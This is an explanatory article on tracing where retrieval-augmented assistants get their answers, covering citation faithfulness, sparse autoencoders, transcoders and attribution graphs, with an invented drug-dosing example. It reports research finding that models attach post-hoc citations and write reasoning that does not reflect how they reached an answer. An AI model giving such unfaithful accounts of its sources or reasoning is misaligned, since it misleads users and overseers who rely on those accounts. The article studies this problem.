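# Sparse autoencoders and transcoders for tracing the sources and reasoning of retrieval-augmented assistants

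## What it means to trace an answer to its sources

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model then writes an answer with those documents in its input. Assistants that search the web, a hospital's guidelines or a firm's files commonly work this way, and many attach citations to their answers. A citation lets the reader check a claim against a document, but it does not show that the claim came from that document, because the model also has a great deal of information from its training and can often answer without any documents.

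Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are separate neural networks that researchers train on a language model's internal activity. They break that activity into features, pieces that people can label, follow from layer to layer, and alter to see what changes. Both come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations a network has learned. In a retrieval-augmented assistant, they might show whether an answer came from a retrieved passage, from training, or from an intermediate step that combined the two. How much they can show depends on how the assistant works and what one asks about the answer.

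### From question to cited answer

Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write the standard pipeline down as follows. A retriever takes the user's query q and picks the k documents in a collection that look most relevant to it. The system joins these passages into one context c and gives the model c together with q. The model, with its parameters θ unchanged, returns the answer it rates most probable given both:

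y = argmax P(y | c, q; θ)

Tracing an answer to its sources is difficult because every answer depends on the parameters θ as well as on c. The parameters hold the model's parametric memory, which is whatever it learned in training and can state without any passage.

The model writes its response y one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the passages, the question and everything written so far. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as drawing the i-th token from p(· | c, q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁), where the r's are the earlier tokens of the response. The model often generates citation markers such as "[2]" in the same way, so it writes a marker at the end of a sentence after it has written the claim. Other systems look for supporting documents in a separate step, after the model has finished its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness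 in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls these later citations unfaithful by design, since they cannot reflect how the model produced the answer. Markers that the model writes along with the answer may reflect this, but they are not guaranteed to.

A citation can be only loosely connected to the source of an answer. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a small open model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then added a four-word phrase from that answer to a retrieved passage summarising an episode of a Batman cartoon, and ran the question again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the cartoon passage, although the Ledger article was still in the input. The model may have taken the answer from the Ledger article both times or recalled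 it both times, so the test doesn't establish where the answer came from. It does show that a citation can follow a superficial match of words. On Wikipedia-based questions, this happened for 9 to 15 per cent of the claims they tested on that model.

### A dosing question

In an invented example, a clinician asks a hospital assistant for a patient's maximum daily dose of a drug. The retriever returns two passages. Passage 1, the patient's record, reports reduced kidney function. Passage 2, a hospital guideline, gives a limit of 20 mg a day for patients with reduced kidney function. The model's parametric memory holds the drug's usual limit, 40 mg a day. The right answer is 20 mg a day, and justifying it requires both passages, because passage 1 contains no dose and the limit in passage 2 applies only if the patient has reduced kidney function.

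*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) includes 249 questions of this sort, built from pages of UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians. One asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The reference page gives 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without any document and 30 mg with the page in its input. When the researchers changed the page's figure to 45 mg, the model answered 45 mg, but when they changed it to 3 mg or 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg.

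These answers are easy to sort because the model's memory and the document contain different numbers, so the number in the output shows which source the model used. If the page had also given 20 mg, the output would have been "20 mg" either way. Wallat and colleagues use the example of the capital of Germany. Whether a model takes "Berlin" from a document or recalls it and then finds a document that agrees, it will print the same sentence with the same citation.

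There is also no general rule for which source determines an answer, so each case has to be examined. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models doctored evidence against claims that the models had judged correctly and consistently without evidence. DeepSeek-V3 kept its correct verdict about 72 per cent of the time and Llama3-8B about 30 per cent. Neither model is recent, but such a wide spread makes it hard to predict what any given assistant will do.

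### Inside the model

The language model in such an assistant is normally a transformer. It turns each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them, so the vector at each token's position is a running sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

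Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer consists of many attention heads working in parallel, and each head moves information between positions, from the streams of earlier tokens to the stream of the current one. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which some papers call a feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. At the top of the stack the model multiplies the final stream by a matrix (the "unembedding") to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into the probabilities from which, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out, the model samples the next token. Leaving aside a normalisation step, with e for the token vector, a and m for the outputs of attention and MLP layers, and U for the unembedding:

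logits = U (e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ)

Because this formula is a sum, a researcher can read off how much each head and each MLP layer contributes directly to the logits of "20" and "40". The formula does not show indirect effects, such as a head changing what later layers receive. The dosing answer depends on the difference between the two logits. If the logit of "20" is higher by 2, the model gives "20" e², or about 7.4, times the probability of "40". *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of difference to measure how much a head favours a false statement in the prompt over the fact the model learned.

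Only attention heads carry information between positions, so a passage can affect the answer only through them. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads that carry information from a passage to the answer. They hid a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco (eat a sandwich in Dolores Park) in a long unrelated text and asked the model about it. They counted a head as copying a token when the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and matched the one the model was writing. A head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence's tokens that it copies this way. Only about 3 to 6 per cent of heads averaged above 0.1, and they called these retrieval heads. When they masked these heads, the model still wrote fluent sentences but invented the recommendation. Masking other heads at random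 had much less effect.

In the dosing case, retrieval heads should be active when the model copies "20" out of passage 2. They are a poor guide to the influence of passage 1, because the state of the kidneys can affect the answer without being mentioned in it. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) objects more generally that a copy-paste score can miss heads that serve paraphrase or reasoning over the text. The score is still used, for instance in *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026).

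Tang and colleagues report that earlier work places the factual associations in parametric memory largely in the MLP layers. However, the model's use of passages and memory does not divide cleanly between attention and MLP layers. Campregher and colleagues studied attention heads that make the model more likely to give the fact it learned, and found that they seem to do this by reducing copying in general, including the copying of true statements. A head can therefore make an answer from memory more likely without storing any fact itself.

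### Three questions about one answer

Writers on RAG use the word "faithful" for several different things, and the confusion matters because different evidence settles each of them.

An answer is grounded if the passages support its claims, which can be checked by comparing the texts. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls this kind of link corroborative and points out that it does not depend on the model, since the same sources would support the same words if another model had written them. A pharmacist could check the answer against the two passages without knowing anything about the software.

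Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a source contributive if it caused the model to make a statement. Removing such a passage should substantially change the response. A citation is faithful if the cited passage influenced the answer. Wallat and colleagues also require the passage to support the statement. The looser definition is more useful for tracing because it includes passages that the model used but misread.

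A faithful explanation accurately describes the internal steps that led the model to its answer. Knowing that passage 1 affected the answer is not enough. The explanation would also have to include, for example, that the record led the model to represent the patient as having impaired kidneys, and that this representation raised the logit of "20" through the rule in passage 2.

The assistant could reach its number in several ways. The table includes one in which the model also learned the reduced dose in training, because its developers could hardly rule out that possibility.

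| Route | Answer | Do the passages support it? | Did passage 1 influence it? | Did passage 2 influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step reasoning: reduced kidney function, therefore the guideline's limit | 20 mg | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copying the only dose in the input | 20 mg | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reduced kidney function, then the reduced dose from memory; citation to passage 2 added afterwards | 20 mg | Yes | Yes | No |
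| Usual limit from memory, no citation | 40 mg | No | No | No |
| Usual limit from memory; citation to passage 2 added afterwards | 40 mg | No | No | No |

If the model recalls the reduced dose and then cites the guideline, the answer is grounded but the citation is unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, and a reader who checks the guideline will find nothing wrong. If the model instead takes the figure from passage 2 but writes "20 mg per dose, three times a day [2]", the citation is faithful because the guideline influenced the answer, yet no passage supports the claim. If the model recalls 40 mg and cites passage 2, the answer is ungrounded and the citation is unfaithful, but a researcher who reports that this is what happened has given a faithful explanation.

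Copying is the case that most requires examining the model's internal computation. The answer is right and the citation to passage 2 is faithful. If the model added "because kidney function is reduced, the lower limit applies", the explanation would be medically sound but would misdescribe how the model reached its answer. If the patient instead had healthy kidneys and the retriever returned the same guideline, a model that copies the only dose in the retrieved text would still answer 20 mg, even though the lower limit would not apply.

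Real answers may well come from a mix of these routes. The residual stream adds up contributions from many components, and Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, stress that models run mechanisms of very different sophistication in parallel. Some of the push towards "20" could come from copying and some from the kidney finding, and each would then be a source of the answer only to a degree.

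### Why the model's written reasoning does not settle it

Many assistants write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not show how the model reached the answer, because the model generates it token by token like the rest of its output. Wallat and colleagues class both citations and written reasoning as self-explanations, and either can be written to fit an answer the model reached another way. An assistant that copies "20" could write the sentence about kidney function only because such sentences usually accompany such answers.

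Written reasoning can also affect the answer, because it becomes input for the tokens that follow. When Wu and colleagues masked retrieval heads in a Mistral model, its performance dropped markedly when it reasoned in writing but hardly changed when it answered directly, presumably because a model reasoning in writing has to keep referring back to the question and to its own earlier steps. A written step may therefore be part of how the model reached its answer, but we cannot tell from the text alone whether a particular step was.

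For *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the real treatments in clinical trial reports with something absurd or dangerous. One model, given a SIM card as the treatment, reasoned that the term might refer to some "flat, possibly absorbable" material and carried on. The nine models sometimes noted in their written reasoning that something was wrong, but their answers mostly followed the supplied evidence and rarely expressed doubt. Experiments that alter the written steps and check whether the answer changes confirm that an answer may not follow from the written reasoning. Finding out which steps a model used requires changing its input or examining its internal activity.

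## How sparse autoencoders and transcoders turn activations into features

An activation is the list of numbers that a model holds at one point in its layers for one token. In an MLP layer, each number is the output of one neuron. If one neuron responded only to reduced kidney function, a researcher could check whether it was active when the assistant wrote "20 mg". But most neurons respond to many unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, which is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. This is called superposition.

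For example, a hypothetical model could represent four concepts in an activation of three numbers. It would add each concept's direction to the activation, multiplied by how strongly the concept is present.

| Concept | Direction |
|---|---|
| Reduced kidney function | (1, 1, 1) |
| Maximum daily dose | (1, −1, −1) |
| Patient is a child | (−1, 1, −1) |
| Drug given by injection | (−1, −1, 1) |

The first number rises with kidney function or dose and falls with the other two concepts, so by itself it doesn't show which concept is present. But if only one or two concepts are present at a time, all three numbers together are enough to work out which ones and how strongly. This requires knowing the four directions, which nobody does in a real model. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a way to learn the directions from the activations. The result is an "overcomplete dictionary", which contains more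 directions than the activation has numbers and uses only a few of them at a time.

### The sparse autoencoder

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe a large set of these tools that Google DeepMind trained on its open Gemma 3 models. In their notation, an SAE with M features turns an activation x into a list f of M feature activations, and then turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

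f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each feature has a row of weights in W_enc. The encoder multiplies these weights by the numbers in x, adds up the products, and adds a constant from b_enc. The activation function σ then sets most of the M results to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each feature has a direction, which is a column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation, adds up the results, and adds the constant b_dec. The error is x minus this sum.

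The three common choices for σ are ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU. ReLU replaces negative results with zero and keeps the positive ones. TopK keeps the K largest results and discards the rest. JumpReLU discards any result below its feature's threshold, which is learned in training.

Training adjusts the SAE's weights, over a very large number of activations, to make a loss as small as possible. The language model itself does not change. For JumpReLU the loss is:

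loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the number of active features, called L0, multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Early SAEs combined ReLU with a penalty on the sum of the feature activations, called L1. This penalty also weakens features that should be active, whereas TopK and JumpReLU better separate choosing which features are active from estimating how strongly they activate. TopK sets the number of active features directly, so it needs no penalty to control it.

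Neither term of the loss measures whether features are meaningful. Researchers hope that if a dictionary can describe activations with few features, those features will correspond to the concepts the model uses, but they have to check this after training.

### A worked example

Suppose an SAE has learned the four directions in the table above. To keep the arithmetic short, each feature's encoder weights are half its direction and the constants are zero. In practice, training determines each of these separately, and *Gemma Scope 2* scales every direction to length one. Just before the assistant writes the dose, the activation is x = (4.1, 0.3, −0.2).

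| Feature | Encoder result | After ReLU | Contribution to x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced kidney function | 2.1 | 2.1 | (2.1, 2.1, 2.1) |
| Maximum daily dose | 2.0 | 2.0 | (2.0, −2.0, −2.0) |
| Patient is a child | −1.8 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Drug given by injection | −2.3 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

The contributions add up to x̂ = (4.1, 0.1, 0.1). The error is (0, 0.2, −0.3), and its squared length is 0.13. TopK with K = 2 and JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 would give the same result. If a third feature came out at, say, 0.1, ReLU would keep it, while TopK and JumpReLU would set it to zero.

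With λ = 0.1, the two active features add a penalty of 0.2, and the loss is 0.33. TopK with K = 1 would keep only the kidney feature, and the squared error would rise to 12.53. Dropping the dose feature would reduce the loss only if λ were above 12.4.

The language model keeps computing with x, not x̂. If the small remainder (0, 0.2, −0.3) contains something that affects the answer, a researcher who looks only at the features will miss it.

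### From one representation to another

An SAE shows what a model represents at one point in its computation. In the dosing case, one SAE before an MLP layer might show the kidney and dose features, and another after it might show a feature for "the lower limit applies". The researcher would not know that the first two had produced the third, because the MLP layer has thousands of neurons, and how each responds depends on everything else in the input.

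One could switch off the kidney feature and see whether the later feature disappears, but this would answer the question for only one input. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give the example of a Polish surname feature that is found to activate a later feature. We can't tell from this experiment whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

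Their alternative is the transcoder, which has the same two parts as an SAE but a different target. Here x is the input to an MLP layer, y is that layer's output, and the transcoder learns to predict y:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

A transcoder feature can therefore detect one thing in the layer's input and write another to its output. For the activation in the worked example, a feature with encoder weights (1, 0, 0) and a constant of −3 gives 4.1 − 3 = 1.1, so it is active. The kidney concept alone, at strength 2.1, would make x equal (2.1, 2.1, 2.1) and give −0.9. The dose concept alone, at strength 2.0, would give −1. ReLU sets both negative results to zero, so at these strengths the feature is active only when both concepts are present. If its decoder direction is the model's direction for "the lower limit applies", the feature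 describes a reasoning step in which the kidney and dose concepts together produce that conclusion.

Researchers can also calculate from the weights how strongly one feature contributes to a later one, and attribution graphs use this to show the steps that lead to an output token.

Dunefsky and colleagues checked whether transcoder features are harder to interpret than SAE features. Without knowing which were which, they judged 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on the same layer of a small model, Pythia-410M. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. The sample is small and comes from one layer, but it gives no sign that transcoder features are harder to interpret.

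A transcoder imitates only an MLP layer, so it does not explain why an attention head attended to the patient's record. It can help to show what the model did with the kidney finding once that information reached the layer. An SAE can be trained on the output of attention layers, as *Gemma Scope 2* does, but this shows which features are present in the output without explaining how they got there. An active kidney feature also does not by itself show whether the model read the finding in passage 1 or assumed it.

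### Cross-layer transcoders

Models often represent the same thing in many successive layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer then finds much the same feature again and again. A cross-layer transcoder tries to avoid this repetition. Each of its features reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues define the predicted output at layer ℓ as a sum over all layers up to it:

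ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) f¹ + W_dec^(2→ℓ) f² + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) f^ℓ

The superscript on f is the layer number. W_dec^(1→ℓ) holds the directions that layer 1 features write into layer ℓ. The loss is the sum of the squared errors for all layers plus a sparsity penalty, so all layers have to be trained together.

Ameisen and colleagues show the effect on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark". The per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at layer 1. The result is much easier to read, but the per-layer version also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer version does not show. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer version misrepresents how it reached "Denmark".

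Neither kind reproduces the MLP layers exactly. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent.

The skip transcoder, a variant that takes less compute, adds a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output, so the features only need to capture what this path cannot. The evidence on it is mixed. McDougall and colleagues found that it improved reconstruction and the resulting graphs in Gemma 3. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode found that it lowered reconstruction error on GPT-2 but generally produced worse graphs. On a small Llama model, they found some overall benefit. They also found cross-layer transcoders generally but not dramatically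 better than per-layer ones, and JumpReLU slightly better than TopK for training them but harder to tune.

### Some features are neurons after all

Neurons now look somewhat easier to interpret than the case for dictionaries assumes. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, looking for features whose encoder and decoder both closely matched those of a single neuron. Such features made up a minority of each dictionary but around half of all feature activations in late layers. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but mixed different meanings at weaker ones.

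Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders far outperform neurons when researchers keep only the strongly active neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski first got the same result on one Gemma model. After they trained a simple linear correction on the neurons' output, however, the neurons kept the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, although they still reconstructed the MLP output less well. Some of what transcoders capture therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

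Dictionaries did better than neurons on narrow concepts. For about 76 per cent of 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best-matching transcoder feature contained the phrase. The figure for neurons was close to zero. Tracing a dosing answer probably requires such narrow concepts, so I would not conclude that neurons can replace dictionaries here, though it would be sensible to try both.

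### How features get their labels

The features in a trained dictionary are numbered but not named. To name one, researchers run the model on a large collection of text and look for what the snippets that most activate the feature have in common. They can also look at which output tokens the feature makes more likely. Dunefsky and colleagues used the weights alone to calculate which tokens would most activate a feature in GPT-2, and found "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to surnames, mainly Polish ones.

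According to Ameisen and colleagues, the easiest features to label are those that respond to specific words, mostly in early layers, and those that promote specific words, mostly in late layers. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label. This is a problem for tracing because an intermediate step such as "this patient has impaired kidneys" may well be a middle-layer feature.

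Developers can't label millions of features by hand, so they have another language model write the labels from each feature's top snippets. McDougall and colleagues also test the labels by giving a model a label and a shuffled set of texts, then asking it which texts activated the feature. If the label is good, the model can identify them correctly. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

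A label that passes such a test is still a hypothesis. If the other texts in the test are about football and cookery, the label "reduced kidney function" will pass even for a feature that responds to any chronic illness, or just to the word "renal". A stricter test would include records that give a poor kidney test result without naming the kidneys, and records of patients whose kidneys are healthy.

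Top snippets can also mislead, because they leave out weaker activations. Ameisen and colleagues studied how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One feature they included was active on the name but more strongly on the word "synergy", so its top snippets would hardly suggest basketball.

Predicting a concept well is not enough either, because a neuron can do so while activating most strongly on other text. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's test on two-word phrases, the best neurons scored 0.988 on average at separating texts with the phrase from texts without it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But their strongest activations almost never fell on the phrase.

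Finally, a label based on snippets describes when a feature is active but not what it does. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team examined a case where a Qwen model given an English prompt began to mix Chinese into its answer. They found a highly active feature that they had labelled as Chinese, and when they suppressed it, the answer came out in English. This is much stronger evidence for the label than a list of Chinese snippets, though one case cannot show that the feature does the same thing everywhere.

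### Which dictionaries exist

Researchers can often download a dictionary for an open model. Google DeepMind (2025) announced *Gemma Scope 2* in December 2025, and Google's *Gemma Scope* page still offers the earlier set for Gemma 2. Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison includes transcoders from Llama Scope, a set for Llama 3.1 8B. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses open transcoders for Qwen3.

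| Dictionaries | Models | Type | Features per dictionary | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B parameters | SAEs and transcoders for every layer | About 16,000 and 256,000; up to 1 million for SAEs at four layers | McDougall and colleagues |
| Gemma Scope 2, cross-layer | Gemma 3, 270M and 1B | Cross-layer transcoders | About 256,000 and 512,000 | McDougall and colleagues |
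| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Transcoders | 8 and 32 times the length of the activation | Shabalin and Piotrowski |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | SAEs for every layer | About 32,000 to 128,000 | *Qwen-Scope* |
| Qwen3 transcoders | Qwen3 | Per-layer transcoders | 163,840 | *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* |

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, publishes code for training cross-layer transcoders and building attribution graphs from them. Lindsey and colleagues also released several trained cross-layer transcoders.

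A wider dictionary is not always better for a given purpose, and the training text also matters. DeepMind trained its main SAEs on the kind of text Gemma 3 learned from, then used conversations to adapt them to the chat versions of the models. It evaluated them on sequences of 1,024 tokens. A prompt with several retrieved guidelines can be far longer and more specialised, so users should first measure the SAEs' reconstruction error on such prompts. Some groups have trained dictionaries on medical text for this reason.

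In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind says it has made fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority, so new releases don't mean that everyone is optimistic about the method.

### What training one costs

Most published estimates of training compute concern cross-layer transcoders, the kind that needs the most. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and three times as much training text, they estimated 3,844 hours. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the two would cost about $630 and $11,500, not counting failed runs, storage or staff.

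Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features in each of the model's 16 layers. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s. The transcoder has roughly 20 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as Llama itself, because every feature needs a separate direction for each layer it writes to.

Storage can be the bigger obstacle. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that storing activations from all layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for a billion tokens would take over 130 terabytes. Draye and colleagues used 300 million tokens and compressed their stored activations from about 20 terabytes to 4, losing some accuracy. Researchers can also compute activations as needed and keep only a small buffer. Per-layer transcoders and SAEs are easier on a small budget because a group can train them for only the layers it wants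 to study.

An SAE needs a model's activations, but a company that sells access to a closed model normally returns only the text. Anthropic could train a transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku because it has the weights, whereas a hospital that rents a closed assistant has to rely on the vendor to do the same. The hospital could instead give the same question and passages to an open model and study that. However, Sun and colleagues found that models differ widely in how far they follow the documents they are given, so the result might not hold for the closed model.

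## What an attribution graph shows, and what its mathematics guarantees

Transcoders show which features were active when the assistant wrote "20 mg", but not which of them led to that answer. An attribution graph covers one prompt and one output token, and shows how much each input token and feature contributed to later features and to the output token's logit. Dunefsky and colleagues worked out the basic calculation, and Ameisen and colleagues extended it to cross-layer transcoders and whole graphs.

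### Building the graph

In the dosing case, the prompt would contain the question, the two passages and the answer up to the dose. A researcher would build the graph for the token "20" like this:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations. Also record each head's attention pattern, meaning how strongly it attends from each token to each earlier one.
2. Substitute a transcoder for every MLP layer. The result is the replacement model.
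3. Add back whatever each transcoder failed to reproduce. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, write this error as MLP(x) − TC(x), the layer's real output minus the transcoder's. These errors enter the graph as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones.
4. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation, which means holding them at the values from step 1.
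5. Compute the edges between nodes.
6. Prune the graph. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then prune the edges between them.
7. Group features that play the same role into "supernodes". Three features that respond to "renal", "kidney" and "eGFR" (a measure of kidney function) could form one supernode.

Ameisen and colleagues call the result of steps 2 to 4 the local replacement model. Its activations and output exactly match the original model's for this one prompt. After freezing, only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers lie between one feature's output and another's input, so the edges are easy to define.

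### One edge, and one feature

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is:

edge(s → t) = a_s × (d_sᵀ J e_t)

Here a_s is the source's activation, d_s its decoder direction, and e_t the target's encoder weights. J is the frozen Jacobian, a matrix that converts a change in the residual stream at the source's layer and token into the resulting change at the target's layer and token. The bracketed term is the edge weight.

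If the two features are at the same token and no attention head is involved, J changes nothing and the weight is the dot product of d_s and e_t, which Dunefsky and colleagues point out is the same for every prompt. Between different tokens, information has to travel through attention heads, and J sums over all the routes it can take. On each route, every head multiplies the signal by its recorded attention and applies its own fixed linear transformation. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so its edge sums one term for each layer it writes to before the target.

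Take an invented target feature, "reduced-kidney limit applies", with three incoming edges:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reduced kidney function" | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| "Usual adult limit" | 1.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.1 |
| Sum | | | 1.0 |

With no bias, the target's input is 1.0, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The kidney feature is the main reason the target is active, and the feature for the usual limit reduces the target's activation.

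### Adding up a passage's share

The same arithmetic works back to the words of the prompt. Suppose the target feature adds 3.0 to the logit of "20", and the token "20" in passage 2 adds another 2.0 directly, through an attention head that copies it. Suppose also that the kidney feature gets all its activation from words in passage 1, and the usual-limit feature gets all its activation from the drug's name in the question. We can calculate each starting point's contribution by multiplying along each path from it to the logit and adding the results. Passage 1, for example, contributes 1.2 × 3.0 = 3.6.

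| Starting point | Contribution to the logit | Share of the net total | Share by influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | 3.6 | 72% | 45% |
| Passage 2 | 2.0 | 40% | 40% |
| Question | −0.9 | −18% | 11% |
| Error node | 0.3 | 6% | 4% |
| Total | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |

The last column uses the measure with which Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs. They drop the minus signs and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these scaled edges, the influence of every node on every other is:

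B = A + A² + A³ + …

The first term covers direct edges, the second covers paths of two steps, and so on. In the example, the target feature supplies 60 per cent of the input to the logit, and the kidney feature supplies 75 per cent of the input to the target. Multiplying these shares gives 45 per cent for passage 1.

Passage 1 therefore accounts for 72 or 45 per cent of the same answer, depending on the measure. Influence always stays between zero and 100 per cent, but it counts the question's 11 per cent as support even though the question pushed against "20". Anyone who reports a passage's share should say which measure they used. Tracing the difference between the logits of "20" and "40" would also be better, since the answer depends on that difference.

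A passage can have a large share of the attribution even when the model recalled the dose from parametric memory, because that memory is stored in the weights and has no node of its own in the graph. If passage 2 names the drug and the name prompts the model to recall a dose limit, the path still starts in passage 2. The researcher has to look at the features along the path to tell recall from copying.

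*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of this general kind for a system close to RAG. The assistant saves facts from earlier conversations and adds the five most relevant to the prompt when asked a question. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, features located at the retrieved facts accounted for 62 per cent of the attribution in the answering step. A feature located at one fact may carry information from earlier text, so this figure doesn't quite measure how much of the attribution traces back to the words of the facts. The researchers also traced only answers that another model had judged correct, so we can infer little about failures from it.

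### What is exact and what is not

The mathematics guarantees only that, in the linearised model for this prompt, the input to each active feature, and each logit, equals the sum of its incoming edges plus any bias. Repeating this step backwards from a logit divides it exactly among the input tokens, the error nodes and the biases.

The sums would be exact even if every transcoder always returned zero, because the error nodes would then contain the whole output of every MLP layer. The guarantee therefore doesn't measure how much of the computation the features explain.

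Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that runs through features rather than error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight given to influential nodes. On a prompt about patent examiners, a graph from cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while a graph from per-layer transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78. Draye and colleagues report about 0.8 and 0.95 for their cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but they used different models and text.

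The scores can be much worse on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. Laboratory tables and clinical shorthand may cause similar trouble if the transcoders' training data contained little of them, so it would be sensible to check the scores on such passages before relying on any shares.

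The graph also leaves out inactive features, although a passage can affect an answer by switching a feature off. If the kidney finding had completely suppressed "usual adult limit", the graph would omit that feature and so wouldn't show why the model didn't answer 40 mg. Ameisen and colleagues address this by comparing pairs of contrasting prompts and examining the features active in at least one prompt. Here, the second prompt could be the same record with healthy kidneys.

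Deleting passage 1 would not necessarily lower the logit by its contribution of 3.6, because the heads would then attend elsewhere and different features would become active. Rerunning the model without the passage directly measures the effect of deleting it.

### Why the model attended to one passage and not another

The graph includes an edge from the "20" in passage 2 because a head attended to that token. The graph shows how much the head carried over but doesn't explain why the head attended to that token, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know where an answer came from.

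Suppose passage 2 listed two limits on separate lines, 40 mg for normal kidney function and 20 mg for reduced function. The patient's record, passage 1, might affect the answer only by making an attention head attend to the second line. The graph would show a strong edge from passage 2 and nothing from passage 1, even though the answer would be wrong without passage 1. So a passage with a share of zero may still have affected the answer.

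Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A to C. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because there was a "B" in the prompt. The graph did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. The researchers report many cases where this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

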